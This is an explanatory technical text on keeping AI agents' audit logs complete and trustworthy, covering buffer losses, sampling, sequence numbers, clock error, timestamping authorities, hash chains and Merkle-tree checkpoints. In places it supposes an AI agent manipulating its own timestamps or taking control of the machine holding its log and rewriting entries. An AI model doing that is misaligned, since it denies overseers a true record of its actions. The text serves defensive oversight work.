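A logging buffer can fill up and lose records, even without a crash, if they arrive faster than another program removes them. *Ellipsis* (2022) describes this in Linux Audit, the logging system built into Linux. In its test, the backlog grew whenever the program that empties the buffer was waiting for processor time. The buffer stayed almost full for most of the run, and Linux Audit lost messages that arrived when the buffer had no space.

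Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, measured how much such tools lose. They studied provenance systems, which record how programs, files and network connections on a Linux machine affect one another. An operator could use one to log the commands an agent runs. The researchers generated a known number of events, for example by starting a small program 50,000 times, and counted how many reached the log:

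loss = (1 − events recorded ÷ events generated) × 100%

Of the five systems tested, four build a graph of what happened as they record, and these lost between 90% and 100% of events in most workloads. The fifth, eAudit, lost none in any workload. It writes a plain stream of system calls, builds the graph later, and gives each processor core its own buffer.

One of the systems, CamFlow, lost about 96% of events in the file test but still produced a graph with 192,000 nodes and 272,000 links. An investigator could easily mistake a record of that size for a complete one. The tests ran tens of thousands of operations in quick succession, so they resemble a burst of agent activity more than a quiet server, which would probably lose far less.

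Larger buffers help with short bursts but not with sustained overload. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (2023) gave three tools the largest buffers they could use without crashing the system. The tools still dropped 52%, 88% and 99% of events when each processor core generated 1.6 million events a second. Recording less can be more effective. *Ellipsis* reduced the number of messages Linux Audit generated, so a modest buffer could avoid losses in normal operation.

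Logging libraries inside applications have similar limits. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets widely used standards for collecting logs and other operational data. Under its *Logs SDK* specification, the standard batching component holds up to 2,048 records in a queue by default and drops any that arrive when the queue is full. It abandons an attempt to send a batch after 30 seconds. If an agent generates 100 records a second and the destination stops responding, the queue fills in about 20 seconds, before the first attempt times out.

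The same component normally sends a batch every second, so a sudden crash loses roughly the last second of records, or more if a backlog has built up. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents sends its traces every few seconds by default, and once more when the program exits. If the operating system kills the program, that final batch is not sent. OpenTelemetry provides a command to send everything at once, and recommends it for cloud services that may suspend a program as soon as it has answered a request. The command may still drop some records if it runs out of time.

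Under the specification, recording an event should also not delay the application or cause an error in it. This is reasonable for a shop's website, which should keep taking orders when its log server is down. An agent that can delete files or send payments may need the opposite rule, under which it does not act until its record is safely stored, although a full disk can then stop it from working. Jing tested whether the governed agent system refused to act under 32 deliberate faults, including an unwritable ledger and a missing policy file, and it refused in 87.5% of them.

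### Sampling, format changes and expiry

Operators discard some records deliberately to save money. OpenTelemetry has a setting, off by default, that drops every log record from runs outside the sample. Sampling works well for estimating average response times but badly for finding rare events. If a company keeps a random 10% of agent runs, and three runs in a month cause harm, the chance that the sample contains none of the three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

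A company can instead wait until a run ends before deciding whether to keep it, and keep every run that triggered an alert or used a sensitive tool. It then has to store each run until it decides, and it will still discard harmful runs that match none of its rules. If it logs how many runs it discarded and under which rule, a later reader can at least distinguish runs discarded by sampling from runs lost to a fault.

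Format changes cause losses that are harder to see. Suppose an update to an email agent's harness renames the field "recipient" to "to". The log database might reject the new records, or accept them and leave the recipient column blank. In the second case, a monitor that searches that column for outside addresses would find none and raise no alert, even though the number of records would be unchanged. Counting how often important fields are empty would catch this.

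Size limits can also cause accidental data loss. OpenTelemetry lets operators cap the number and length of the fields in a record, and a long tool result could exceed the cap. Under the specification, the library should print a warning in its own log when it discards a field, but an investigator might never open that log.

Retention limits can also remove the records that would fill a gap. OpenAI suggested that affected customers consult their own identity and change-management logs for the missing period. A customer that kept those logs for 90 days would have deleted its entries for 20 November on 18 February, the day before OpenAI opened the incident. Microsoft raised its default retention period for audit logs from 90 to 180 days after Chinese hackers broke into American organisations' email accounts in 2023, according to Help Net Security. The Western Australian government's security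 centre, WA SOC, recommends 12 months.

### Queues and acknowledged delivery

A queue holds records while their destination is unavailable, and how well it protects them depends on where it stores them. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* guide describes three arrangements for its Collector, a program that receives records from applications and forwards them.

| Where records wait | What they survive | What can still destroy them |
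|---|---|---|
| The Collector's memory | A short outage at the destination | A crash of the Collector, a full queue, or an outage longer than the retry limit (five minutes by default) |
| A file on the Collector's disk | A crash or restart of the Collector as well | A failed or full disk, or an outage longer than the retry limit |
| A separate message queue such as Kafka | A long outage on the receiving side | Failure of the message queue, expiry of records in it, or failure to reach it in the first place |

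The limit the queue reaches determines which part of an incident is lost. A full queue rejects new records, so the log keeps the start of the incident but omits what followed. When retries run out, the Collector discards its oldest records, so the log lacks the start.

None of these queues can protect a record that never enters them. OpenAI used Kafka, the most robust of the three arrangements, but the misconfigured service could not write to it. The guide lists misconfiguration among seven ways data can be lost.

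Records can also disappear between queues. Traditional network logging sends each message once without checking whether it arrived. Acknowledged delivery is safer because the sender keeps its copy until the receiver confirms that it has stored the record, and resends it if no confirmation comes. The receiver should confirm only after writing the record to disk. If it confirms earlier and crashes before the write finishes, the record is lost because the sender has already deleted its copy.

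Resending a record creates a duplicate if the receiver stored the first copy but its confirmation was lost. An email agent that sent one message might then appear to have sent two. To prevent this, the sender gives each record a unique identifier before the first attempt, and the receiver discards any record whose identifier it already has. Discarding records with matching contents instead would be risky, because an agent may really have sent the same email twice.

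### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

Sequence numbers can serve as those identifiers and also reveal losses. Each source numbers its own records 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the collector looks for gaps. In the following example, an email agent's harness has reached number 41.

| What the agent did | Record number | Did the record reach the collector? |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a folder | 41 | Yes |
| Read a report | 42 | Yes |
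| Emailed the report | 43 | No, the network lost it |
| Deleted the draft | 44 | Yes |
| Tried to email three people at once | None, because the harness did not record the attempt | No |
| Emailed a colleague | 45 | No, the computer crashed first |

The collector has received records 41, 42 and 44. Once enough time has passed for late arrivals, the gap shows that record 43 existed and is missing, but not what it contained. Nothing indicates that record 45 existed, because a run that ended normally after 44 would look the same. The attempt to email three people leaves no gap in the numbering, and would leave none even if record 45 had arrived, so only a record from outside the harness could reveal it.

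If every run ends with an entry that gives its final sequence number, the absence of that entry shows that the end of the record is missing. It does not show how many other records are missing, but the source can help narrow this down by regularly sending its latest sequence number to the collector during the run.

The source must assign each record a sequence number before the record enters any buffer. If it numbers records as they leave, those that a full buffer drops never receive numbers, so their loss leaves no gap in the sequence. If a restart resets the count to 1, the collector may mistake new records for duplicates of old ones. Adding an identifier for each run or restart avoids this.

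Separate numbering for each source would also have exposed the losses in Jing's ledger. When writer B overwrites writer A's record, A's next record reveals a gap in A's sequence. If both writers had calculated the next number from the last line of the file, they could have chosen the same number, and there would have been no gap after one record overwrote the other.

Heartbeats are regular status messages like those from the volcano sensors in Ecuador. If heartbeats arrive every minute and then stop, the collector can detect within a minute or two that the source or the connection has failed. If each heartbeat includes the latest sequence number, the collector can also detect records missing from the end of a sequence. In the example, a heartbeat containing the number 45, sent just before the crash, would have shown that one more record was due.

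Heartbeats are useful only if they take the same route as the records. OpenAI's misconfigured service was still answering requests, so a check that it was alive would have passed for the whole three months. A heartbeat published by the service as an audit event through Kafka would have failed from the first day. Even a heartbeat that takes the full route can miss a fault that affects only some types of event.

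### Alerts on falling volume

Operators can catch many of those faults by counting records of each type and raising an alert when a count falls unexpectedly. A total for the whole log is too coarse. If a platform logs 10,000 events a day and 50 of them record new access keys, losing all 50 reduces the separate count to zero but lowers the total by only half a percent, which looks like normal variation.

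When events are rare, an operator cannot rely on waiting for the count to look wrong. If events occur independently and a period contains m of them on average, the chance that it contains none is e^(−m). With 50 new keys a day, about five are due in any 2.4 hours, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1%, so an operator can suspect a fault the same morning. If a company deletes one project a week on average, three weeks without a deletion still happen by chance about 5% of the time.

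Partial losses are also difficult to detect. Under the same assumption, a count that averages 1,000 records a day typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. The 9.66% loss that Jing measured with two writers would remove about 97 records, three times the usual variation, and would probably stand out. At 100 records a day, the same loss would remove about 10, which is the same as the usual variation. Real activity also changes with weekends, holidays and new customers, so operators have to set wider limits or accept more false alarms.

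Volume alerts depend on a sound baseline. If a new service has never published its audit events, its normal count is zero, so there is no drop to detect. OpenAI's case would have been easier to detect, because the events had been arriving before the split and then stopped. The alert also has to work when logging fails, so the software that counts records should not depend on the publishing path it is checking.

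## Establishing when something happened

Sequence numbers and heartbeats help an operator identify missing records, but they do not date the records that arrive. Investigators often need to know the order of events as well as their dates. In the email case, the agent complied with the firm's policy only if a person approved the email before the agent sent it. The two records that could show whether approval came first are from different machines with different clocks.

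### Event, receipt and storage time

A record can carry a storage time, which is when the collector finished saving it, in addition to its event time and receipt time. The event time comes from the source's clock, while the receipt and storage times come from the collector's. Gaps between these times can reveal faults, as in these four invented records from an agent's harness.

| Record | Event time | Receipt time | Storage time | Likely explanation |
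|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | 09:00:01 | 09:00:02 | Normal delivery |
| 2 | 09:10:00 | 09:40:00 | 09:40:01 | The record waited in a buffer, or someone wrote it late |
| 3 | 09:50:00 | 09:50:01 | 10:35:00 | The collector had a backlog |
| 4 | 11:00:30 | 11:00:00 | 11:00:01 | The two clocks disagree |

The neighbouring records can help explain record 2. If everything the harness logged between 09:10 and 09:40 arrived in one burst, the connection was probably down. If the other records arrived on time, record 2 was more likely backfilled.

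Record 3 matters for determining what the operator could have known. A monitor that searched the stored log at 10:00 would have missed it, although the collector had received it ten minutes earlier.

Record 4 apparently arrived before the event it describes. That is impossible, so the harness's clock must have been at least 30 seconds ahead of the collector's, although the record does not show which clock was wrong. A harness clock that is behind is harder to spot, because the error looks like a delivery delay:

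receipt time − event time = delivery delay + (collector's clock − harness's clock)

Because the delay cannot be negative, if the smallest gap in a day's records is 0.4 seconds and the difference between the clocks was steady, the harness's clock was at most 0.4 seconds behind. It could still have been ahead, because a longer delay would hide the difference. Limiting the error in both directions requires a message that travels the other way.

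*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format for AI agents that requires an event time in every record but has no field for a receipt time. A collector that uses the format would have to add receipt and storage times itself.

### Clocks for durations and clocks for dates

A computer's system clock gives the date and time, and software sometimes corrects it. Many computers do this with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), as defined in *Network Time Protocol Version 4* (Mills et al., 2010). NTP removes small errors gradually but corrects large ones by setting the clock directly, so the time can jump.

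Suppose a harness starts a tool call at 14:00:10, the call takes five seconds, and NTP sets the clock back eight seconds while it runs. The call then seems to end at 14:00:07, three seconds before it began. If the clock had instead jumped forward eight seconds, the call would seem to take 13 seconds. That error is more dangerous because nobody would have reason to question it.

Programs should measure durations with a monotonic clock, a counter that only moves forward. NTP times its intervals with a running count of seconds. But a monotonic clock cannot show the date or time of an event, because its starting point is arbitrary. Its readings usually reset when the machine restarts and cannot be compared with readings from another machine.

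A harness can record the system time, the monotonic clock reading and an identifier for the current restart in every entry. In the example, the system clock moved back three seconds while the monotonic clock moved forward five, so a reader can work out that the system clock was set back eight seconds.

Dates should be in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which has no time zones or daylight saving. When local clocks go back an hour in autumn, 01:30 occurs twice, and a log in local time may not show which one an entry refers to. A smaller problem is that UTC occasionally adds a leap second, which many timestamp formats cannot represent. UTC also does not correct the record if a device has the wrong date, as one phone did in the Niger Delta survey.

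Sharif's format requires each timestamp to state its offset from UTC and forbids any timestamp earlier than the previous one in the same session. The rule would catch some clumsy forgeries, but when NTP correctly sets a fast clock back, the harness has to stop logging until the clock catches up, write an incorrect time, or break the rule. It would be better to log the correction as an event and rely on sequence numbers for the order.

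### Measuring the difference between two clocks

NTP estimates the difference between two clocks from one request and one reply. Suppose the clock on the authorization server in the email case is five seconds fast, and the server requests the time from a time server. The request takes 30 milliseconds to arrive, the time server takes 10 milliseconds to respond, and the reply takes 50 milliseconds to come back.

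| Timestamp | Event | Clock | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | The request leaves | Authorization server | 10:00:05.000 |
| T2 | The request arrives | Time server | 10:00:00.030 |
| T3 | The reply leaves | Time server | 10:00:00.040 |
| T4 | The reply arrives | Authorization server | 10:00:05.090 |

Mills et al. give formulas for the offset, which is how far the time server's clock is ahead of the other clock, and the delay, which is the total time the two messages spent on the network.

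offset = ½ × [(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)] = ½ × (−4.970 − 5.050) = −5.010 seconds

delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2) = 0.090 − 0.010 = 0.080 seconds

The estimate is wrong by 10 milliseconds, because the formula assumes that both messages took equally long. To see how large this error can get, call the true offset θ, the outward delay x and the return delay y. Then:

1. T2 − T1 = θ + x, because the request took x to arrive at a clock that differs by θ.
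2. T3 − T4 = θ − y, by the same reasoning for the reply.
3. The estimated offset is half the sum of these, which is θ + (x − y)/2. The error is therefore (x − y)/2.
4. The measured delay is x + y. Neither x nor y can be negative, so the difference between them cannot exceed their sum, and the error cannot exceed half the measured delay.

Here, half the delay is 40 milliseconds, so the true offset lies between −5.050 and −4.970 seconds. The error would reach 40 milliseconds only if one of the two messages took no time to arrive.

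Repeating the measurement of clock offset does not help if messages always travel more slowly in one direction. Mani, Cao and colleagues (2020) use a simple model to show that unequal delays directly cause offset errors even under ideal conditions, and they consider this the most important source of error. They were aiming for accuracy of about a microsecond, but an error limit of 40 milliseconds is tight enough for most questions about an agent's actions.

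In the email case, this error would move the logged approval to 10:02:16, one second after the delivery. Subtracting the measured offset puts the approval at about 10:02:11. Even with a full second of rounding error in each log, the approval came first, provided the gateway's clock was right.

The limit on the clock's error grows after each measurement because the clock drifts. By default, NTP allows for a drift of 15 parts per million, or about 1.3 seconds a day. If the authorization server lost contact with its time server for four days, the drift allowance alone would exceed five seconds. The approval and the delivery were actually four seconds apart, so the timestamps could no longer prove which came first. Errors are far smaller in normal operation. Mills et al. put the error for typical clients on a fast local network within a few hundred microseconds.

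NTP makes its current error limit available to other programs, so a harness could log it beside each timestamp. An investigator could then determine the order of two events recorded on different machines, but only if their timestamps differ by more than the sum of the two error limits.

### Ordering events without trusting clocks

Records can also establish an order without any usable timestamps. Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), defined a relation called "happened before" with three rules:

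- If one process performs event a and then event b, a happened before b.
- If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, a happened before b.
- If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if the rules do not place either one before the other. They may have happened hours apart, but neither could have affected the other through the system.

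To support this relation, a log needs sequence numbers within each source, which cover the first rule. For the second rule, each record of a received message has to include the identifier of the record of its sending, so that a reader can trace an effect back to its cause.

Suppose agent A asks a tool server to remove a confidential page from a report, and agent B fetches the report from the same server and emails it to a customer. The clocks on all three machines show different times.

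| Record | Event | Time on that machine's clock | Cause named in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Agent A asks the server to remove the page | 10:00:07 | None |
| S1 | The server removes the page | 10:00:00 | A1 |
| A2 | Agent A receives confirmation | 10:00:09 | S1 |
| B1 | Agent B asks for the report | 10:00:05 | None |
| S2 | The server sends the report | 10:00:03 | B1 |
| B2 | Agent B receives the report | 10:00:07 | S2 |
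| B3 | Agent B emails the report | 10:00:08 | B2 |

The references show that the server removed the confidential page before it sent the report, so the customer did not receive that page. S1 comes before S2 in the server's own sequence, S2 led to B2, and B2 led to B3. The agents' timestamps alone would suggest that the customer did receive the page, because they place B's request for the report two seconds before A's request to remove the page.

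This depends on the server numbering its records in the order it changes and reads the file. If it handled several requests at once and numbered them on arrival, it could have numbered the removal first but carried it out second.

The records do not show which agent made its request first, because nothing connects A1 and B1. They also do not show whether agent A had received its confirmation before B sent the email. An investigator should leave such pairs unordered instead of choosing the order that makes the better story. A connection between two events shows only that the earlier one could have influenced the later one.

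Lamport also described a counter, now usually called a logical clock, that numbers events. Each process raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message. The receiving process moves its own counter past the attached value if necessary. Here A1 and B1 would both get 1, S1 would get 2, A2 and S2 would get 3, B2 would get 4 and B3 would get 5. An effect always has a higher number than its cause, but a higher number does not prove that an event came later. B3 has a higher number than A2, for example, but the two are concurrent.

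Investigators can also use the references to compare the clocks afterwards. The server must have removed the page after A sent its request and before A received the confirmation, between 10:00:07 and 10:00:09 on A's clock. The server's clock read 10:00:00, so it was between seven and nine seconds behind A's. By the same reasoning, it was between two and four seconds behind B's. This method applies the NTP formulas to ordinary tool calls, and the delay of each call sets the error limit. Sharif recommends comparing an agent's timestamps with those in tool servers' responses because an agent that controls its own clock can manipulate its timestamps.

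Sharif's format requires the record of a tool's response to refer to the record of the call, but both records are in the agent's log. The format has no field for the tool server's own record identifier, so operators would need to add one to connect the agent's log to the server's.

References miss causes outside the system. In Lamport's example, someone makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes another request on a different computer. The system may place the second request first, because it has no record of the call. The same can happen if an employee reads agent A's answer on a screen and types an instruction to agent B. Lamport suggests that the caller give the friend the first request's timestamp, so that the friend can ask for a later one. Similarly, the employee could paste the identifier of A's answer into the instruction to B.

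### Proving a date to an outsider

A customer or regulator may not believe an operator's timestamps, because the operator controls the clocks and the logs. A hash chain shows the order in which its entries were computed, but not when they were computed. On 1 June, an operator could write three months of invented entries, date them from March to May and compute the whole chain in seconds. The chain would also pass Sharif's check that the timestamps never go backwards.

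An outside party can establish the latest date a record could have been created. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161, defines how a timestamping authority does this.

1. The operator computes the hash of a record and sends only the hash, so the authority never sees the record.
2. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs everything and returns the result, called a token.
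3. The operator checks the token and keeps it with the record.
4. Later, an outsider computes the record's hash again, compares it with the hash in the token and checks the authority's signature.

If the record's hash matches the hash in the timestamp token, the record existed before the authority issued the token. A token can also state its accuracy. If a token has a time of 12:00:00 and an accuracy of one second, the authority issued it between 11:59:59 and 12:00:01. If two such tokens are dated 1.5 seconds apart, their times do not show which was issued first, because the gap is less than the sum of their accuracies. An authority can avoid this problem by guaranteeing that the times in its tokens follow the order in which it issued them.

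A token for the latest hash in a chain covers all the entries before it, so the operator does not need a token for every entry. A checkpoint, a signed summary of a log at one moment, works similarly if the operator deposits it with a party it does not control and that party records when it arrived.

A timestamp token is only as reliable as the authority that issues it. Adams and colleagues allow an organisation to run its own authority for internal use, but an outsider in a dispute with a company has little reason to trust that company's authority. A thief who steals an authority's signing key can create tokens with false early dates. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a log of all the tokens it issues, or that users obtain tokens from two authorities. They also recommend timestamping old tokens again, because signing keys become less secure with age.

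A record must have been created after a certain moment if it contains something that nobody could have known before then, such as a random number that a public service publishes at a fixed time. That moment is the record's earliest possible date. The number must be too long to guess. A lottery draw of six numbers from 49 has only about 14 million possible results, so a forger could prepare a version of the record for each one in advance and keep the version that matched.

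An operator can combine the two methods to bracket a record in time. Suppose the harness in the email case keeps a hash chain on 6 March:

1. At 14:00:00, a public service publishes a long random number, and the harness copies it into entry 500.
2. The harness logs the email as entry 512, with an event time of 14:03:20.
3. At 14:05:00, a timestamping authority issues a token for the hash of entry 520, with an accuracy of one second.

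Entry 512 depends on the random number because the chain links it back to entry 500. The hash of entry 520 depends on entry 512. The harness must therefore have computed entry 512 between 14:00:00 and 14:05:01. More frequent random numbers and tokens would narrow this interval.

An outsider can now tell that the entry existed before the recipient complained the next day. The bracket does not prove that the agent sent the email at 14:03:20 or that the entry is true. It also does not prove that the text is new, because the harness could have copied an old approval into a new entry. The firm could also have obtained tokens for two different versions of the log and later shown only the more convenient one. RFC 3161 tokens do not identify who requested them, so an outsider could not discover the other version from the token they were shown.

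### Catching a dishonest time source

All these methods except logical ordering depend on someone's clock. NTP clients compare several servers and discard those that disagree with the rest, but they cannot prove to anyone else that a server gave the wrong time. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) specifies an experimental protocol that provides such proof.

A Roughtime client sends a server a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The server replies with the time and an error limit, and signs the reply in a way that depends on the nonce, so the reply must be newer than the nonce. The client then creates the nonce for the next server by hashing the whole first reply with a new random value, so the second reply must be newer than the first. The client queries at least three servers in turn, then queries them again in the same order.

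For every pair of replies, the client checks that:

earlier reply's time − its error limit ≤ later reply's time + its error limit

Suppose three servers each state an error limit of three seconds, but the third is ten minutes fast. In the first round they report 12:00:00, 12:00:01 and 12:10:02. These times pass the check because ten minutes might have gone by before the third reply. In the second round, the first server reports 12:00:03. The third server's earlier reply means that it was already at least 12:09:59, but the first server's later reply means that it was no later than 12:00:06, so at least one of these replies must be wrong.

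The client can send the signed replies to others as a report, and anyone can check the order of the replies and the contradiction between them. The report proves that at least one server gave the wrong time, but not which one. In the example, the second server agrees with the first, which suggests that the third is wrong, unless the first two are colluding.

Roughtime gives times and error limits in whole seconds, so it can date a log but cannot order tool calls a few milliseconds apart. It would also miss a server whose time is wrong by less than the error limits. An attacker on the network can also delay messages. The client may detect the longer delay but cannot prove the attack to a third party, according to an earlier draft, the IETF's *Roughtime* (2022).

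The same replies can establish a time range for log entries. A harness can copy a signed reply into one entry, which shows that the entry was written after the reply. It can then use the hash of a later entry, mixed with a random value, as its next nonce. The reply to that nonce shows that the later entry already existed.

The protocol is still at an early stage. In spring 2026, the editors of internet standards documents were preparing to publish Ladd and Dansarie's specification as experimental, and operators in the *proto roughtime* discussion group reported at least two running public servers. The specification leaves open who should review reports and remove dishonest servers from the list. Until there is a process for this, an AI operator that detects a false time can prove it but may have nobody to report it to.

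### Marking backfilled records

Sometimes an operator has to write a record late, for example after a crash or a lost connection. A backfilled record can be good evidence if readers can tell that it was backfilled and see where its contents came from. In the earlier example of an agent's numbered log, the network lost record 43, which described the agent emailing a report. If the mail gateway logged the message, an engineer could use that log to fill the gap the next morning.

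| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 60, the next free number |
| Type | Backfilled |
| Time of writing | 7 March, 09:20:00 UTC |
| Event time | 6 March, between 14:03:15 and 14:03:25 UTC |
| Basis for the event time | Gateway log entry, with a clock error of up to five seconds |
| Author | The engineer's account |
| Record it replaces | 43 |
| Still unknown | The file that the agent attached |

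The new record should not take the number 43, because the sequence would then appear complete and a reader would think that the harness had recorded the email at the time. The event time is also better given as a range, because the gateway's clock is not precise enough to support a single value such as 14:03:20. A token from a timestamping authority would prove that the engineer had written the record by that morning, before any later dispute about the email.

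Sharif's format partly addresses this by requiring an agent that has crashed to add a recovery record documenting the gap. If the agent never wrote a closing record, a monitoring system should create one and give crash recovery as the reason.

But the format's single timestamp is awkward for backfilled records, because it should hold the time of the event but cannot be earlier than the previous record's timestamp. The engineer could not enter 14:03 on 6 March without breaking that rule, and entering 09:20 on 7 March would misdate the email. One solution is to treat the backfilling as the event, with a timestamp of 09:20 on 7 March, and put the email's time in an additional field. Software that reads the log must then use that field to place the email on a timeline.

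## Making later changes to a log visible

An engineer who honestly fills a gap in a log adds a new record and leaves the old ones unchanged. But someone with access to the file could edit an old record, and an ordinary log would show no sign of the change. Hash chains and checkpoints can reveal such an edit if a reader checks them.

### Linking each record to the one before

In a hash chain, each link is the hash of the previous link joined to the new record:

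link n = hash(link n − 1, record n)

The first record has no predecessor, so the program uses a fixed value, such as a row of zeros, in place of the previous link. Suppose the harness in the email case writes three records, and someone later changes the recipient in the second. The hashes below are invented and have four characters, while real ones usually have 64.

| Record | Stored link | Link recomputed after the edit |
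|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the report | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| 2. Emailed the report to the press address (edited to "the firm's lawyer") | b27c | 05e1 |
| 3. Deleted the draft | 91d4 | 6ab8 |

Record 3 has not changed, but its link no longer matches either, because it depends on link 2. The links of any later records would also fail to match. The first mismatch shows the reader where to look.

Everyone who checks the chain has to hash the same bytes. Two programs can write the same record with its fields in different orders and get different hashes, which would look like tampering. Sharif's format for agent logs therefore prescribes a standard way of writing out a record before hashing it.

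In that format, each record contains the hash of the record before it but no hash of its own contents, so the newest record is unprotected until another follows.

### Checkpoints held by someone else

Whoever stores the log can hide the edit to record 2 by replacing the stored links b27c and 91d4 with 05e1 and 6ab8, so that every link matches.

A checkpoint kept elsewhere prevents this. Before the edit, the keeper sends a customer or an auditor a short signed statement that the log has three records and ends in link 91d4. The rewritten log ends in 6ab8, so it doesn't match the checkpoint.

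The checkpoint protects only the records that existed when the keeper made it. If a firm deposits one every hour, someone can edit a 14:10 record at 14:50 and rebuild the chain before the 15:00 checkpoint. Sharif's format computes a hash of the whole session when the session closes, and Sharif recommends storing the hash in a separate append-only system. This works well for a ten-minute task, but an agent that runs for three weeks in one session would have no session hash until the end. However, the format also allows timestamp tokens on individual records.

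Someone also has to compare the log with the checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that a keeper who knows nobody will audit a checkpoint can safely falsify the records it covers. Auditors can check only some of the checkpoints, as long as the keeper cannot predict which ones. If they check a random 5%, a keeper who falsifies 50 checkpoints has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of escaping detection.

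### Proving that one record is in the log

Hash chains are inefficient for checking a single record. To show that a record belongs to a log, the keeper must supply everything that came after it, so that the reader can recompute the chain up to the checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach estimate that the proof for a random record in a log of 80 million might take up 800 megabytes. They used a tree of hashes instead and reduced the proof to about 3 kilobytes.

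Their design builds on the Merkle tree, in which a program hashes the records, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. That last hash is the root. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records:

- A, B, D and F are the hashes of records 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- C is the hash of A and B, and G is the hash of D and F.
- H, the root, is the hash of C and G.

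The checkpoint contains only H. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the keeper sends the record together with F and C, and the reader does the rest:

1. Hash record 3 to get D.
2. Hash D and F to get G.
3. Hash C and G, and compare the result with H in the checkpoint.

The reader never sees the other three records, which helps when they contain other customers' data.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of records adds only one level. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records has 20 levels, so with 32-byte hashes the proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. A hash chain of the same length would need about half a million hashes on average, or nearly 17 megabytes.

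### Proving that a log has only grown

A reader who kept last week's checkpoint may also want to know whether this week's log still contains the earlier records. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) notes that a log's keeper might add an entry today and find it convenient to remove it tomorrow.

Suppose the log had four records last week, with root H, and has eight now. The four new records form their own tree, with root K. The keeper sends K, and the reader hashes H and K together. If the result matches the new root, the first four records are unchanged, because any edit to them would have changed H. The proof is a little longer when the old records do not fill a complete branch. In Crosby and Wallach's example, the proof for a log that grows from three records to seven contains five hashes.

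Certificate Transparency uses both kinds of proof on the public internet. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and Certificate Transparency publishes them in Merkle-tree logs so that site owners can spot certificates they never requested. When someone submits a certificate, the log first returns a signed promise to include it within a stated time. The promise does not prove inclusion, so someone has to check later that the certificate was added. An agent log that issued similar promises would need the same check.

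Crosby and Wallach also extended their tree so that a keeper can prove that search results are complete. Suppose a harness flags every record of an agent sending data outside the firm. Each branch of the tree is marked as flagged if it contains any flagged record and as unflagged otherwise, and the hashes cover these marks. When an auditor asks for all flagged records, the keeper opens every flagged branch and supplies only a hash and the mark for each of the others. If the keeper presented a flagged branch as unflagged, the root would no longer match.

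The harness has to set the flags correctly when it writes the records, and the log's designers have to choose the searchable properties at the start. The proof also covers only what is in the log. Within those limits, the proof would let an auditor confirm that a list of outgoing emails is complete without reading millions of routine records.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The 2009 prototype processed 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures.

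### Erasing keys to protect earlier entries

Some machines write logs for hours without contact with anyone who could hold a checkpoint. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey describe a way to protect the entries that such a machine wrote before an intruder took it over. Cryptographers call this property forward integrity, and Bellare and Yee gave it a formal definition. The method works as follows:

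1. The logging machine and a trusted machine share a secret starting key.
2. For each entry, the logging machine extends a hash chain and uses its current key to compute an authentication code for the new link. Nobody can compute a valid code without that key.
3. It hashes the key to produce the next one, then erases the old key.
4. When the trusted machine receives the log, it works out every key from the starting key and checks the codes.

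Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after it has written entry 100 and replaced the key. The intruder finds key 101 but cannot run the hash backwards to recover key 60, so any new version of entry 60 would have an invalid code. The intruder can still delete old entries and write anything from entry 101 onwards. An intruder who takes over before the machine has replaced key 100 can falsify entry 100 too.

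This method would be useful if an AI agent gained control of the computer holding its own log, because the entries from before the takeover would stay protected. The protection depends on the machine having erased the old keys. A backup that still held key 40 would let the agent rewrite every entry from 40 onward.

Forward integrity does not protect against an operator who is dishonest from the start and keeps a copy of the first key. The trusted machine can also forge entries, because it can compute the same keys, so the codes are weak evidence to an outsider. Later designs use public-key signatures to avoid this second problem.

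Schneier and Kelsey present the method as a compromise for machines with poor connections. If a reliable and secure connection is always available, they recommend sending each entry to the trusted machine immediately. Most agents in data centres have such a connection, so forward integrity is more useful there as a backup during outages.

### Cutting off the end

If someone removes the last 20 records of a hash chain, the rest is still a valid chain, because no earlier link depends on them. The same is true of a log with forward integrity. The remaining sequence numbers also have no gap, just as when a crash destroys the latest records.

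To detect that records have been removed from the end of a log, a reader needs evidence created after those records were written. For example, if a checkpoint states that the log had 500 records, a reader who finds only 480 can tell that some are missing. Records written after the last checkpoint can still be removed without detection, which is another reason to make checkpoints often.

Schneier and Kelsey's logging machine also closes each log by writing a final entry and then erasing its last key. An intruder who arrives later cannot cut the log to 80 entries and close it there, because that would require key 81. An intruder who arrives before the log closes cannot do this either, and can only leave a shortened log unfinished. The trusted machine can then detect that something went wrong, but a crash would also leave an unfinished log. Deleting the whole log would be detected too, because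 the logging machine sent the trusted machine a message when it started the log.

### Showing different logs to different readers

Even with timestamp tokens, the firm in the email case could keep two versions of its log, one in which a person approved the email and another in which nobody did. Readers can catch the firm by comparing checkpoints. If two signed checkpoints both describe a log of 500 records but have different roots, they prove the firm signed two versions. If one describes 500 records and the other 600, readers can ask for proof that the longer log extends the shorter one, which the firm cannot provide if the two versions conflict. Crosby and Wallach require everyone who submits a record to pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is honest.

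Independent organisations called witnesses make the comparison routine. Each witness signs a checkpoint only after verifying that it extends the last one the witness signed. Readers reject any checkpoint without enough witness signatures.

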